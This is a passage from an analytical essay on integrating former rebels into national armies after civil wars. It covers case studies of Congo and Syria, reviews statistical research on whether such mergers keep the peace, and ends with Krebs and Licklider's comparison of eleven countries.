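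Congo's plan called for a deep merger. Under a process called *brassage*, French for "brewing", fighters from different groups went to common camps, where trainers split up the old units and formed mixed brigades to serve elsewhere in the country. But the groups held men back, and President Joseph Kabila kept a large presidential guard outside the process, much as Mugabe did with 5 Brigade. The mixed brigades got little pay or support and collapsed when they had to fight. Licklider blames politicians, who he says deliberately destroyed the merged army because they did not want a strong one.

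One group of officers from the Rwandan-backed rebels then went in and out of this army for a decade. Laurent Nkunda refused a post in it in 2003 and helped seize the eastern city of Bukavu and hold it for several days in 2004. He later founded the National Congress for the Defence of the People (CNDP), which presented itself as a protector of Congolese Tutsi. In 2007 the government eased its terms and let his men join mixed brigades without leaving their home province of North Kivu. They drew army pay and spread into new areas while still obeying Nkunda. The arrangement broke down within the year, and by late 2008 the CNDP was threatening the provincial capital, Goma.

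Rwanda arrested Nkunda in January 2009 as part of a deal with Kabila. Bosco Ntaganda, the CNDP's military chief, took its fighters into the army and became a general, although the International Criminal Court wanted him for war crimes. The government and the CNDP signed a peace agreement on 23 March. Former CNDP officers got senior posts in the east. They kept their own chain of command, refused transfers to other provinces and made money from mines and roadblocks.

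In 2012 the government tried to break up this network by moving its officers out of the east, and it came under pressure to arrest Ntaganda. Several hundred soldiers mutinied. They called themselves the March 23 Movement, or M23, after the 2009 agreement, which they accused the government of breaking. As at Bor, the attempt to separate former rebels from their home region set off the mutiny. But unlike the southern Sudanese of 1983, Nkunda and Ntaganda had several years' experience of getting better posts by fighting.

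Maria Eriksson Baaz and Judith Verweijen, who interviewed many Congolese soldiers, argue in *The Volatility of a Half-Cooked Bouillabaisse* (2013) that this kind of merger fed the violence it was meant to stop. A commander who left the army and caused enough trouble could expect to return with a higher rank. Officers who had stayed loyal saw former rebels promoted over them and had a reason to desert. Villagers whose local enemies were now in the army had a reason to form militias, which could then demand posts too.

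A government that decides to stop rewarding rebels will find it hard to stick to that policy. When an armed group is outside Goma and the army can't defeat it, handing out a few generals' posts does less harm than losing the city. Everyone knows this, so no one believes the government when it announces that there will be no more posts. Rwanda's support for M23 made it even harder to refuse posts, because a mutiny that would otherwise have run out of men and ammunition could get more from across the border. Rwanda has denied backing M23, but United Nations investigators documented its support in detail.

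M23 captured Goma in November 2012 and held it for eleven days. A year later the army defeated it with help from a UN combat brigade, and this time the government did not take its fighters back into the army. They went to camps in Uganda and Rwanda and waited for an amnesty and a return home that came slowly or not at all. M23 started fighting again in late 2021. So refusing to reward the rebels did not end the cycle either, at least while they had a foreign sponsor and the government did not keep its other promises.

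M23 took Goma in January 2025 and Bukavu in February, and set up its own administration in the territory it held. In November the government and M23 signed a peace framework in Qatar that left the future of M23's fighters for later talks. In December M23 captured Uvira, on Lake Tanganyika, and then announced that it would withdraw.

In 2013 Licklider called Congo's merger "a total failure". Three years later Krebs and Licklider listed Congo among the countries with "something approximating durable peace", but since 2021 the earlier assessment has looked more accurate.

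### Syria: as a bloc or one by one

The Syrian government and the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) agreed to merge early on, then argued for ten months over whether the SDF's fighters would enter the army in their own units or as individuals. Ahmed al-Sharaa's forces had overthrown Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, while the SDF, which had been the main American partner against the Islamic State, held most of the north-east. *Syrian Democratic Forces*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), puts the SDF's strength in 2025 at around 100,000.

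Sharaa, now president, and the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, signed an agreement on 10 March 2025 to merge the north-east's civil and military institutions with the state's by the end of the year. It also provided for a ceasefire and guarantees of Kurdish rights. The state would take over border crossings, an airport and oil fields, according to *From agreement to dissolution*, a timeline by Alalouni (2026) for Syria's state news agency. Aron Lund, a Syria analyst, told The New Arab that the main dispute was whether the SDF would dissolve and its members join as individuals, or whether it would join as a bloc with its own organisation.

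A massacre days before the signing gave the SDF a reason to want its own units. Fighters had killed Alawites, another minority, and it was unclear which government forces had taken part. The Washington Institute expected the killings to make the Kurds less willing to give up all their military autonomy.

The government first insisted that SDF fighters join the army individually, then became more flexible, and later returned to that demand, Rudaw reported. According to a Reuters report relayed by Noon Post, the government was at one point open to reorganising about 50,000 SDF fighters into three divisions and some smaller brigades, if the SDF gave up some of its chains of command and let other army units into its territory.

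| Date | How SDF fighters would enter the army |
|---|---|
| 10 March 2025 | Left open |
| 4 January 2026 (draft) | Three divisions and two specialised brigades |
| 18 January 2026 | As individuals, after security checks |
| 29–30 January 2026 | Four brigades, three of them in one division |

Neither side hurried. An official of the SDF's political wing said the March agreement was "not bound by a short timeframe", according to The New Arab's *Syria SDF integration agreement trudges along amid tensions*. Al Majalla's *How the US got the SDF to capitulate to Damascus*, which relies heavily on unnamed officials, attributes the delay to what each side expected to happen. The government expected the United States to move away from the SDF as Syria regained international recognition, while the SDF expected the government to get stuck in fighting elsewhere in the country. So each believed it would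 get better terms later, and at least one of them had to be wrong. In Sudan in 2023, by contrast, both generals had reason to fear delay.

The draft of 4 January 2026, which Al Majalla published, set dates for the transfer of control. The SDF was to nominate the commanders of its divisions and brigades on 15 January. The defence ministry had until 1 February to check them, and if it announced nothing by then, they would count as accepted. From that date, the units would obey the minister's orders and fly the national flag. The SDF would hand over its fighters' names in batches of 2,000 at first and 5,000 from March. Its divisions would keep their own names and numbers until 1 August. The government would have gained formal control almost at once, but the formations would have remained intact under commanders the SDF had chosen.

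The meeting to discuss the draft broke down halfway through, and the government accused the SDF of stalling. Two days later government forces attacked the SDF's remaining districts in Aleppo, then advanced east. Al Majalla says that Arabs made up 70 percent of the SDF, and many of them now changed sides or went home as Arab tribes rose against it. By 18 January the SDF had lost about 80 percent of the territory it held at the start of the month, according to EUAA. The American envoy, Tom Barrack, told Abdi, "We will not fire a single bullet for you."

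Under the ceasefire of 18 January, SDF members would join the army and police as individuals after security checks, as the government wanted. The Middle East Institute's *Integration or conflict in northeastern Syria* reports that the two sides were still working from those terms on 27 January, two days before the deadline. But the agreement they reached on 29 January and announced the next day let the SDF enter in four brigades.

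The government was winning, but it had reasons to make this concession. The SDF had withdrawn into mainly Kurdish areas, which Abdi called a red line and promised to defend. President Donald Trump telephoned Sharaa on 26 and 27 January to urge him to keep the ceasefire, while members of Congress threatened legislation to protect the Kurds. The United States would not fight for the SDF, but it seems to have discouraged the government from destroying it. The delay still left the SDF with a much worse deal. Instead of three divisions and two specialised brigades, it got one division and a separate brigade in the border town of Kobani, under an army division based in Aleppo.

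The agreement kept the army five to ten kilometres outside the towns and left local security forces inside the mainly Kurdish ones. It did not settle the question of command, which the two sides were still negotiating in April, along with the ranks of SDF officers and the future of the Kurdish police. The government announced in early May that the four brigades had joined the army. On 20 August Abdi declared the merger complete and said the struggle for Kurdish rights in the constitution would continue, according to Xinhua's *Syria's Kurdish-led group announces completion of integration into state institutions* (2026). Five days later he dissolved the SDF "as an independent military force", according to Reuters' *Syria's Kurdish-led SDF dissolves as part of integration with Damascus* (2026).

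An official close to the January talks had told Al Majalla that the brigades would take about 22,000 fighters, which would have been most of the SDF's non-Arab members if Al Majalla's figures are right. By August only about 5,000 had joined, according to SDF officials cited in Al-Monitor's *SDF chief Kobane’s Damascus visit a high wire act for Syria’s Kurds* (2026). The officials expected a few thousand more to follow, but the future of thousands of others, and of their weapons, had not been settled. The government now faces the problem that Zimbabwe had with ZIPRA's reserves, because armed men outside the merged army may be waiting for work or to see whether the deal holds.

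The SDF no longer exists as a separate force, though some of its former fighters still serve together near their homes. In October 2026 the Hasakah Brigade was stationed at three bases in the north-eastern province of Hasakah, according to the Kurdish news agency ANHA's *Hasakah Brigade* (2026). Abdi is now an adviser to Sharaa. In November he was still discussing how to merge the Kurdish police in the town of Derik, according to ANHA's *Mazloum Abdi discusses integration with Dêrik ISF* (2026).

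The Women's Protection Units, the Kurdish women's force, remain outside the merger. The army has no women, so they have been negotiating with the interior ministry instead. Their spokesperson, Ruksen Mohamed, wants them to become a special forces unit with its own command, according to The New Region's *YPJ says must maintain ‘autonomy’ as Syria integration talks continue*. She gave the interview days after attackers in Hasakah assaulted displaced Kurds trying to go home, and she said such attacks were meant to weaken or prevent the merger. Groups of the women went to the ministry's academy and returned in early November. By mid-month they were still waiting for posts and salaries, according to ANHA's *Technical arrangements delay completion of integration process for YPJ* (2026).

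## What statistical studies find

Sudan, Rwanda, Congo and Syria are evidence that a merger can lead to fighting, but four countries cannot show how often this happens, or how many other wars a merger has prevented. Few researchers have tried to find out by comparing dozens of civil wars and checking whether fighting restarted less often where former enemies had combined their forces. Licklider called the early results "contradictory".

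One of the earliest studies, and the most encouraging, is Hoddie and Hartzell's *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (2003). It examined the 16 peace agreements of 1980 to 1996 that required former enemies to share or divide military power. Peace was more likely to last where the parties carried out those terms completely, and the difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce it. *Civil–Military Relations and Civil War Recurrence* lists Hoddie and Hartzell among the scholars who explain such results by signalling, since a party that really gives up control of its forces shows that it means to keep the peace.

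The study's measure covers more than military integration. It includes the Dayton agreement, for example, which divided military power in Bosnia without merging the armies. So the result is evidence for keeping promises about armies, whatever those promises were. With only sixteen cases, the study can also control for few other features of a war, such as its length or death toll.

Hartzell and Hoddie later widened the comparison in *Crafting Peace* (2007) to all negotiated settlements of civil wars between 1945 and 1999. The settlements most likely to last were those in which former rivals shared or divided political, military, territorial and economic power. Because these arrangements occurred together, the separate effect of the military ones is hard to isolate. Parties willing to share all four kinds of power may also have already been readier for peace.

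Glassmyer and Sambanis studied agreements to bring rebels into the army and found no significant effect on peace in the short or long term. They attribute this in part to the agreements, which were often badly designed and only partly carried out, so they could not give anyone a credible guarantee. They also think a merger is unlikely to work without a wider political settlement, and that outside money and monitoring may help.

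A finding of no significant effect is only weak evidence that mergers have no effect, because there have been so few civil wars. Suppose that war restarts after 40 percent of settlements without a merger and after 30 percent of those with one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that valuable improvement at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 350 settlements of each kind. Krebs and Licklider cite a count of only 128 civil wars from 1945 to 2006. Data like these could reliably reveal only a very large effect.

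### Promised mergers and finished ones

The findings of Hoddie and Hartzell and of Glassmyer and Sambanis could both be right, because signing an agreement is different from carrying it out. Bolte, Joo and Mukherjee (2021), in *Security Consolidation in the Aftermath of Civil War*, point out that research on merging rebels into armies almost always records promises, many of which are not kept. Such data treat Rwanda's 1993 agreement, which never led to a merger, the same as South Africa's, under which thousands of guerrillas became soldiers. Mozambique's army would be recorded at its planned size of 30,000, although only about 12,000 men joined.

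Counting promised mergers together with completed ones hides any effect the completed ones have. If completing a merger cut the risk of renewed war from 40 percent to 20, a broken promise changed nothing, and half of all promises were broken, countries that promised a merger would have an average risk of 30 percent. Merging would then seem half as effective as it was. If broken promises make war more likely, as they may have done in Congo, the average could be no better than with no promise.

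Counting only completed mergers creates the opposite error, because a merger takes time and can only be completed while the peace lasts. In a hypothetical set of 16 agreements, the mergers have no effect on peace and take two years to finish. Four agreements collapse in the first year. Of the remaining 12, six finish their mergers and six don't, and two countries in each group later go back to war. The failure rate is then 2 in 6 with a completed merger and 6 in 10 without one, so mergers that have no effect appear to cut the risk of war from 60 percent to 33 percent.

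Hoddie and Hartzell's comparison is open to this objection, since a war that restarts early would interrupt the work on the army. Differences in trust could also explain the result. In Mozambique, for instance, Renamo held back its men until outsiders had eased some of its doubts.

Bolte and colleagues address the timing problem by recording when each merger happened. They studied militias that had fought on the winning side in civil conflicts from 1989 to 2014, and they count a group as integrated only once the process has substantially changed it and its units formally belong to the army. Guatemala's Policía Militar Ambulante, a paramilitary force, met that standard two years after the war ended, so the peaceful years before then don't count in the merger's favour. Dating alone can't remove the influence of trust, because the parties that get along best may still be the ones that complete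 a merger.

### Rebels kept apart and militias taken in

Bussmann, a political scientist at the University of Greifswald, studied how rebels enter the new force. In her data on 77 post-conflict societies, civil war was more likely to recur if the rebel forces stayed separate during military integration, and also if the military played an important role in the economy. Both results changed little when she tested each factor alone.

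Her sample includes Bosnia, Lebanon, Mozambique, Rwanda, South Africa, Sudan and Zimbabwe, but also Spain, the United Kingdom, Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago, where rebels were never likely to get half of the army. Many of these cases can help explain why conflicts recur but are of very little use for working out how to arrange a merger.

Bussmann also points out that people who still feel threatened, by spoilers outside the peace process or by a neighbouring state, have a reason to keep their forces, and that the same threat makes peace more likely to fail. Separate units may therefore be a result of danger as well as a cause of it, and this objection applies to her own finding. Sudan's southern battalions are difficult to interpret for the same reason. A data set would probably record them as separate and the war of 1983 as a recurrence, which would count against separation, even though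 the attempt to move the battalions set off the fighting.

*Integrated Militias Can Increase the Risk of Civil War Renewal* (Koren and Mukherjee, 2022) links bringing armed groups into the security forces with more war, which seems to contradict Bussmann's finding. Koren and Mukherjee collected data on 160 armed groups in 144 post-war settings up to 2014. These groups had fought on the winning side as militias, paramilitary units, village defence forces or allied rebels, unlike the defeated or bargaining rebels of the earlier studies. Koren and Mukherjee recorded whether each group had entered the security forces, as individuals or as whole battalions, and whether it had entered politics, for instance as a legal party. For each year after the war, they noted whether a conflict with at least 25 combatant deaths had broken out.

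Their fullest model controls for a long list of other influences:

- the country's population, income per head, political openness, oil revenue, military spending and number of soldiers;
- the length of the war, the number of rebel troops, and whether the rebels were offered demobilisation or legal power sharing;
- the number of pro-government groups still active after the war.

With all of these held at typical values, the model predicts that conflict will have returned by year 12 in 94 percent of settings where such groups had joined the security forces and 45 percent of those where they had not. The model predicts a return to conflict for 43 percent of groups that entered politics and 64 percent of those that did not. Koren and Mukherjee describe the two results as a 45 percent higher risk and a 21 percent lower one. The 21 percent is a difference in percentage points. By their own numbers,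 the difference for the security forces is 49 points, and the risk slightly more than doubles.

Only the security result is statistically significant. The political one could easily be due to chance, and Koren and Mukherjee acknowledge that they can't safely conclude that political integration reduces the risk. The security figures are also slightly inconsistent. In the same model, the yearly risk increases by 250 percent, which would raise a 12-year risk of 45 percent to about 88 percent, not 94. The discrepancy matters little to the argument, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

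Koren and Mukherjee attribute the danger to conflict inside the army. Senior officers seldom welcome a rival organisation whose members have little training and perhaps a criminal past, so they fill the important posts with their own people. The militia's commanders resent this and try to keep control of their old followers. They can now use army weapons and official authority to take revenge on former rebels or start a mutiny. A political party gives the same people income and recognition without the weapons. Sudan's RSF closely fits this description, though its war with the army began nine years after the data end.

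The effect also depended on how the first war ended. Where rebels had won, taking their armed allies into the security forces made no significant difference to the risk of renewed conflict. The risk rose most after negotiated endings, to 15 times as high. So few conflicts restarted within each group that an ordinary model gave unrealistically large effects, and Koren and Mukherjee had to apply a correction to get this figure. It is better evidence that the risk rose than of how much it rose. They suggest that when rebels gain a share of power, the militias that fought them fear revenge and are more tempted to act first, using their position in the army.

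However, governments don't choose at random which militias to keep. Bolte and colleagues, including Mukherjee, found that governments are more likely to break up a militia that is ethnically different from the country's rulers. They are most likely to absorb one when the army is moderately well organised. Such an army has the resources to take in the militia and is still flexible enough to accept the change, but it can't be sure that it could destroy the militia later if necessary. A government that expects the rebels to return also has a reason to absorb its militias. In that case the danger of war would cause the merger, and controlling for factors such as oil revenue and income would not remove the effect.

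The Bussmann and Koren–Mukherjee results are therefore compatible. Rebel forces that remain outside the army may threaten the state, and militias brought into the army may threaten the rebels. A government could create both problems at once by absorbing allied militias and leaving former rebels out.

### Victory, settlement and reform of the security forces

Studies disagree partly because they define a new war differently. Koren and Mukherjee's threshold is 25 combatant deaths. Toft (2010), in *Ending Civil Wars*, includes only wars that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, with the stronger side suffering at least 5 percent of the deaths. The 5 percent rule is meant to exclude massacres and genocides, so neither the killing of civilians in Matabeleland nor Rwanda's genocide would count on its own as a civil war. Under these stricter rules, far fewer peace settlements appear to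 fail.

Toft grouped wars that began after 1940 by how they ended and compared how many in each group restarted. Her counts are small.

| How the war ended | Wars | Restarted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government victory | 48 | 8 | 17% |
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 | 6% |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 | 31% |

Overall, 12 percent of victories broke down, compared with 22 percent of settlements. The settlements that failed were in Angola, Iraq, Lebanon, the Philippines and Sudan. If Toft had classified two of these five as successes, the failure rate for settlements would have been 13 percent, almost the same as for victories. The raw gap could easily be due to chance.

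The effect becomes larger after Toft controls for whether the war was about ethnic or religious identity, whether it was about territory, and the total and monthly death tolls. In this model, which covers 116 wars, a negotiated settlement raises the chance of another war by 27 percentage points compared with all other endings, and a victory lowers it by 24. Rebel victories seem to account for most of this reduction. But the result for rebel victories is statistically significant only in Toft's one-sided test, and would narrowly miss the usual threshold in the more common two-sided test. When she added income per head, the results for rebel victory and negotiated settlement were no longer significant, which she attributes to missing income figures for more than half of the wars.

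Toft's explanation is that most settlements offer fighters money and help to become civilians but give only secondary attention to security-sector reform, the rebuilding of the army, police and other forces meant to keep order. Leaders tempted to break the agreement then have little to fear. A victorious side already has a working force, and a victorious rebel group has usually had to become efficient and popular to win. Toft wants settlements to include what makes victories last, so that the new state has forces that can punish whoever goes back to war. She does not recommend letting wars run until one side wins.

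Toft's main example is Uganda, where Yoweri Museveni's rebels won in 1986 and then absorbed soldiers from the armies they had defeated. As in Rwanda after 1994, the merger came after a victory and on the victor's terms, so we can't tell from it whether the same army would have held together under a negotiated deal. Toft also mentions the Lord's Resistance Army's long insurgency in northern Uganda.

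None of her statistical models includes a measure of security-sector reform. They show, with the reservations above, that wars ending in victory restarted less often, and her account of the security forces may explain why. *Promoting Sustainable Peace and Development after Civil War* (2017), a doctoral dissertation, tests the effects of reform more directly. It uses wars that ended between 1985 and 2006 and reports statistical support for the benefits of reform. Its detailed case is El Salvador, where political violence fell after 1992 and health and education improved. El Salvador's former rebels did not merge with its army, though some joined a new police force. Reform can therefore succeed without military integration, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

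Toft's recommendation also conflicts with one reason for merging armies, which is to protect the weaker party. A force that can punish anyone who breaks the settlement can also crush that party, unless it has a real share in commanding the force. Zimbabwe had a functioning army by 1982, and the government used its power against ZIPRA's officers, among others.

### How the choice of wars can mislead

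The way countries come to have merged armies affects all of these comparisons. Hartzell found that international mediation was the best single predictor of a merger. Licklider, who reports this finding in Sustainable Security, adds that merging armies is relatively easy for outsiders to carry out. Mediators tend to arrive where the parties can't make peace unaided. If they then recommend mergers, the countries with merged armies will include an unusual number of hard cases.

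An invented example shows how badly this can distort the results. It has 100 hard wars and 100 easy ones. Without a merger, 60 percent of the hard wars and 20 percent of the easy ones restart. A merger lowers the risk by 10 percentage points in both groups, to 50 and 10 percent. Outsiders arrange mergers in 80 of the hard wars but only 20 of the easy ones. The table gives the number of wars that restart.

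| | Hard wars | Easy wars | All wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a merger | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 42 of 100 |
| Without a merger | 12 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 28 of 100 |

Mergers lower the risk of war by 10 points in every country, but a researcher who looks only at the last column will conclude that they raise it by 14.

Control variables are meant to compare hard wars with hard ones and easy wars with easy ones, which would give the right answer. But nobody can directly observe how hard a war is to settle, so researchers use substitutes such as its length and death toll. If a substitute sorted three quarters of the wars correctly, which would be quite good, 47 percent of the wars labeled hard would restart after a merger, compared with 37 percent without one. Among the wars labeled easy, 33 percent would restart after a merger and 23 percent without one. Mergers would still appear to raise the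 risk by about 10 points, so the control would have removed less than a third of the harm falsely attributed to them.

The error can also make mergers look more effective than they are. If leaders agree to merge mainly where they already trust each other, mergers will follow 80 of the easy wars and 20 of the hard ones. Even if merging has no effect, 28 percent of the merged countries will then return to war, compared with 52 percent of the others. South Africa may be such a case, because the ANC and the old government had settled who would rule before they combined their forces.

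Hartzell's finding makes the first pattern more plausible than the second but doesn't prove it. Mediators may avoid the most hopeless wars. They may also bring peacekeepers and money, which could reduce the risk on their own and make the merger look more effective than it is. A researcher could control for mediation, but if mediation and mergers nearly always occur together, few unmediated mergers will be left to compare.

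Wars that end in different ways can differ a great deal before they end. In Toft's data, wars that ended in a negotiated settlement had lasted 173 months on average, compared with 66 for those that ended in victory. Her controls for deaths and intensity address some of this difference, and she reports that adding the length of the war did not change her results. Parties that could not defeat each other for fourteen years may still differ from the rest in ways that no data set records, such as how well each could hide an army in the hills.

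### Soldiers near retirement in Burundi

One way around the problem is to compare people within one army who were placed in different groups by chance, instead of comparing countries. *Perils or Promise of Ethnic Integration?* (Samii 2013) does this for Burundi. Tutsi officers had dominated the old army, which fought rebels who were mostly Hutu in a civil war that began in 1993. The settlement gave Hutu and Tutsi equal shares of the new force.

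Scholars disagreed about how such a quota would affect soldiers. Findings from social psychology suggest that people become less prejudiced when they work with members of another group in a shared institution. Many political scientists expected the reverse, because a quota reminds everyone which group they belong to and may "freeze" the identities they fought over.

Comparing the attitudes of soldiers in the mixed army with those of men who had left would not show whether serving together had any effect. Those who most disliked the former rebels may have been the first to leave, in which case the soldiers who stayed would seem more tolerant even if serving together had changed nobody. Samii instead used the army's retirement age, which made some soldiers leave for a reason unrelated to their opinions. Men just below the limit could stay and serve beside their former enemies, while men just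 above it had to leave. The two groups might have had similar careers and fought in the same war, and their dates of birth determined which side of the limit they were on. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design because researchers look for a jump in the results at the cutoff.

The data came from interviews in the summer of 2007 with members of the old government army, some of whom were serving in the new force while others had returned to civilian life. According to the study's online appendix, the interviewers chose the civilians by drawing a random sample, in several stages, from lists of former soldiers who had registered for benefits.

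Samii found that service in the mixed army reduced prejudiced behaviour. It did not make ethnicity more important to the soldiers, which critics of quotas had feared it would. Samii also judged the new army as a whole to be cohesive, despite the brutality of the war and the extensive use of quotas. That judgement concerns one army with nothing to compare it to, so it is much weaker evidence than the retirement comparison.

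The method works only if soldiers cannot change their recorded ages to influence whether they retire, and if nothing else that affects prejudice changes at the cutoff. The second condition is hard to meet here because a man who retires also loses his army job, moves into a civilian community and may collect benefits. Samii therefore compared life in a mixed army with retirement from it, and part of the difference could come from having a salary and a purpose. A comparison with soldiers in an army that kept the two groups in separate units would isolate the effect of mixing, but Burundi had no such army.

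The result also applies most directly to men near retirement who had served the old government. They had spent their careers in uniform and may have found it easier than others did to treat another soldier as a colleague. A young man who had just left a rebel group, or a Hutu officer serving under one of the men in this sample, might react differently.

However well it measured prejudice, Samii's study could not show whether the merger kept Burundi at peace, because the soldiers on both sides of the age limit lived in the same country and experienced the same peace. Less prejudice might make soldiers less willing to join a rebellion or attack civilians. But wars usually begin with decisions by leaders, and a commitment problem can lead them to fight even without hatred. The study does undermine the claim that mixing recent enemies by quota must make them hate each other more.

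### What researchers can now measure

Newer data record more precisely what the parties promised. Earlier data sets usually coded disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration as a single yes or no. Palik, Rivera Celestino and colleagues (2025), in *Disarmament, demobilization, and reintegration in peace agreements (1975–2021)*, coded them separately for peace agreements around the world. They found at least one of the three in 47 percent of agreements and all three in 26.9 percent. More than two in five of the agreements with at least one therefore lacked another, a difference that a single yes-or-no variable would have missed.

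The distinction matters for the theory of why rebels refuse to disarm. An agreement that takes away their weapons but offers no help afterwards leaves them vulnerable. One that sends them home with two years' pay, as Mozambique's did, may weaken their leaders without making the fighters want another war. If a study counts both agreements as "yes", their effects can cancel out and the study will show no average effect. Palik and colleagues also found that different conditions predict different combinations of terms, so studies that group the terms together may be mixing several kinds of peace process.

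The data set, produced at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), also records the involvement of third parties, who take part in more than half of the agreements that contain at least one of the three elements. Researchers can use these records to examine the kind of selection that Hartzell found, for example by comparing agreements that third parties only helped to negotiate with those where they also had to supervise disarmament. The vast majority of the terms do not mention women or children who fought, so fighters like those in Syria's Women's Protection Units would often have no written promise to appeal to.

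These are percentages of agreements, not wars. Mozambique signed several agreements between 1992 and 2019, and a long, unsuccessful peace process can add more to the total than a short, successful one. Reintegration here usually means a return to civilian life rather than a place in the army. To study military integration, researchers would have to record army places separately and follow what happened to them. The Peace Accords Matrix, which tracks how far parties carry out their agreements, could supply part of that record.

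The rest of the information would have to come from the armies: how many men from each side joined, in which units, at what rank, and how many were still serving five years later. A data set that recorded each army only once would miss any later fall in a side's share, such as Renamo's in Mozambique and ZIPRA's in Zimbabwe.

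## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the five main countries on points that most data sets leave out, such as who commanded the new army and which forces stayed outside it.

| | Zimbabwe | South Africa | Mozambique | Lebanon | Bosnia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the war ended | Settlement in 1979, then an election | Negotiated handover, election in 1994 | Peace agreement in 1992 | Taif agreement in 1989, last fighting in 1990 | Dayton agreement in 1995 |
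| Who set the army's terms | The elected government, with British advice | The old army and the ANC, mostly on the old army's terms | Both sides, in the peace agreement | The army command, under Syrian influence | Commissions backed by the High Representative and NATO |
| Individuals or units | Individuals | Individuals | Individuals | Individuals | Units |
| Share of command | ZIPRA had about a third of officers in 1981, under a fifth by 1990 | Old army dominant at first, first MK chief in 1998 | Joint command until 1995, then one chief | Fixed shares for each sect | One of the three top posts for each community |
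| Forces left outside | 5 Brigade and a party militia | No large force | Renamo's armed guards | Hezbollah | Police, including Republika Srpska's |
| Outside enforcement | Only advisers after independence | Only a British referee | UN operation until 1995 | Syrian army until 2005 | NATO-led, then EU troops, still present |
| What followed | About 20,000 deaths in the 1980s, a coup in 2017 | No return to war | Fighting again from 2013 | No new civil war, Hezbollah still armed | No return to war, threats of secession |

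Mixing soldiers within units does not explain which countries stayed at peace. Zimbabwe had mixed battalions and its government still attacked ZIPRA, while Bosnia kept the rival sides' infantry in separate units and has had no new war. Outside enforcement does not explain it either, since South Africa stayed at peace without it and Mozambique had eighteen years of peace after the UN left.

Later violence is more closely associated with forces left outside the merged army. In Zimbabwe, Mozambique and Lebanon, one party had its own armed force, which did much of the later fighting. This agrees with Bussmann's finding about rebels who stay separate, although in Zimbabwe the government built the separate force. Five countries are too few to prove much, and here too the expectation of trouble may explain both the separate forces and the later violence.

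### Krebs and Licklider's argument

Krebs and Licklider make a similar objection to the whole case for merging armies. They compared eleven countries: the five in the table plus Burundi, Congo, the Philippines, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Sudan. Countries with deeper mergers were less likely to go back to war, but they found no country where the merger could persuasively explain either the peace or its collapse.

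They argue that the same political conditions produce both a deep merger and a lasting peace. Leaders who have given up on winning, and whose aims are compatible with the other side's, send their men to the new army and let them mix with former enemies. These leaders would probably have kept the peace even without a merger. Leaders who expect betrayal hold back men and weapons, and their distrust weakens both the army and the peace. A failed merger is therefore mostly a symptom of political conditions. According to a summary by the research service GSDRC, it can also mean that there was never a settlement both sides would accept.

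In the Philippines, for example, the Moro National Liberation Front made peace because it was losing the war. Its weakness explains why its merger with the government's army was shallow and why a rival, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, became the main rebel force and kept fighting. On this account, a better-designed merger would not have ended the war. Krebs and Licklider therefore reject the idea that merging armies is an engineering problem that competent planners can solve.

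They sort their cases into three groups:

- shallow mergers after which substantial violence resumed, in the Philippines, Rwanda, Sudan and Zimbabwe;
- shallow or partly shallow mergers with something close to durable peace, in Bosnia, Congo, Sierra Leone and South Africa;
- deep mergers with fairly durable peace, in Burundi, Lebanon and Mozambique.

Experts usually attribute the peace in Burundi and Mozambique to stalemate and exhaustion rather than to the army, even though both countries had deep mergers. Lebanon also had a deep merger, but its politics prevent the army from keeping the peace inside the country.

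Krebs and Licklider say in Good Authority's *Uniting warring armies after a civil war sounds like a good idea* (2016) that they finished their research in early 2015. Congo has since gone back to war. Mozambique was already a doubtful case, because Renamo had been fighting in 2013 and 2014. That fighting was far smaller than the civil war, so "fairly durable" is defensible. Calling the merger deep is harder to defend, because by the end of 1995 Renamo no longer shared the command and most of the soldiers came from the government side.

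How deep Zimbabwe's merger appears depends on when it is judged. In August 1981 it looked deep, with mixed battalions and a deputy commander from ZIPRA. It became shallow after the government arrested ZIPRA's leaders and many of their men fled. The violence was one reason the merger was shallow by 1990, so anyone who judged its depth by the army of that year could mistake an effect of the violence for its cause.

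Decisions like these can change the result. In Krebs and Licklider's grouping, violence returned after all four mergers in the first group and none of the other seven. If violence were spread at random among the eleven countries, this would happen about once in 330 times. If Mozambique and Congo instead count as returns to violence and Zimbabwe counts as a deep merger, violence returned after all three remaining mergers in the first group and three of the other eight. That would happen by chance about one time in eight.

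Under this revised grouping, Zimbabwe would count as a deep merger without lasting peace. That makes it less certain that deep mergers and peace go together, and harder to argue that the same conditions produce both. But it doesn't support the claim that a deep merger protects the peace.

Good conditions might also keep the peace by leading the sides to merge their armies. A merged army could solve the commitment problem even if only sides that wanted peace would agree to one. Comparing the eleven cases can't settle whether mergers help keep the peace, because Licklider chose only countries that had tried a merger. He started with a list of 22 agreements and chose cases that qualified scholars were willing to write about. The comparison lacks cases like El Salvador, where former rebels did not join the army and political violence fell.

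### Testing the five mechanisms

If a merger keeps the peace, researchers should be able to observe how. Licklider asked his case authors whether they had seen any of the five mechanisms described in the opening section. In Sustainable Security he reports that only the claim about the army as a symbol received "even a few assents". Williams reviewed the project's book in *Military Integration After Civil Wars* and found slightly more support. Several chapters mentioned the benefits of an army that protects every group, the Mozambique chapter gave some support to the claim about trust, and the Philippines chapter gave some to the claim about jobs. Williams found no real evidence that joining worked as a signal.

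Zimbabwe counts against the claim that joining a merged army is a costly signal. ZANLA and ZIPRA both joined while keeping troops in reserve, so they gave up little by joining. Handing over those troops would have been a costly signal.

Lebanon's army has avoided war with any large community since 1990, but it did not defend government supporters in Beirut from Hezbollah in 2008. A community that fears another armed group therefore still has a reason to keep its weapons, even if the army itself is no threat to it. Krebs and Licklider conclude in *United They Fall* that merged armies do not usually provide communal security.

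Army jobs cannot explain much of the peace in Mozambique, because most fighters went home instead of joining. In the Philippines, the army found former members of the Moro National Liberation Front very useful against their Islamic rivals, though the war against those rivals continued. Using an army to provide jobs can also make it too large. Williams warns Somalia against this because so many people there could claim to be former fighters, and gives South Sudan's "hugely bloated and unprofessional" army as an example. That army had agreed in 2006 to absorb a rival force, and South Sudan later fell into civil war.

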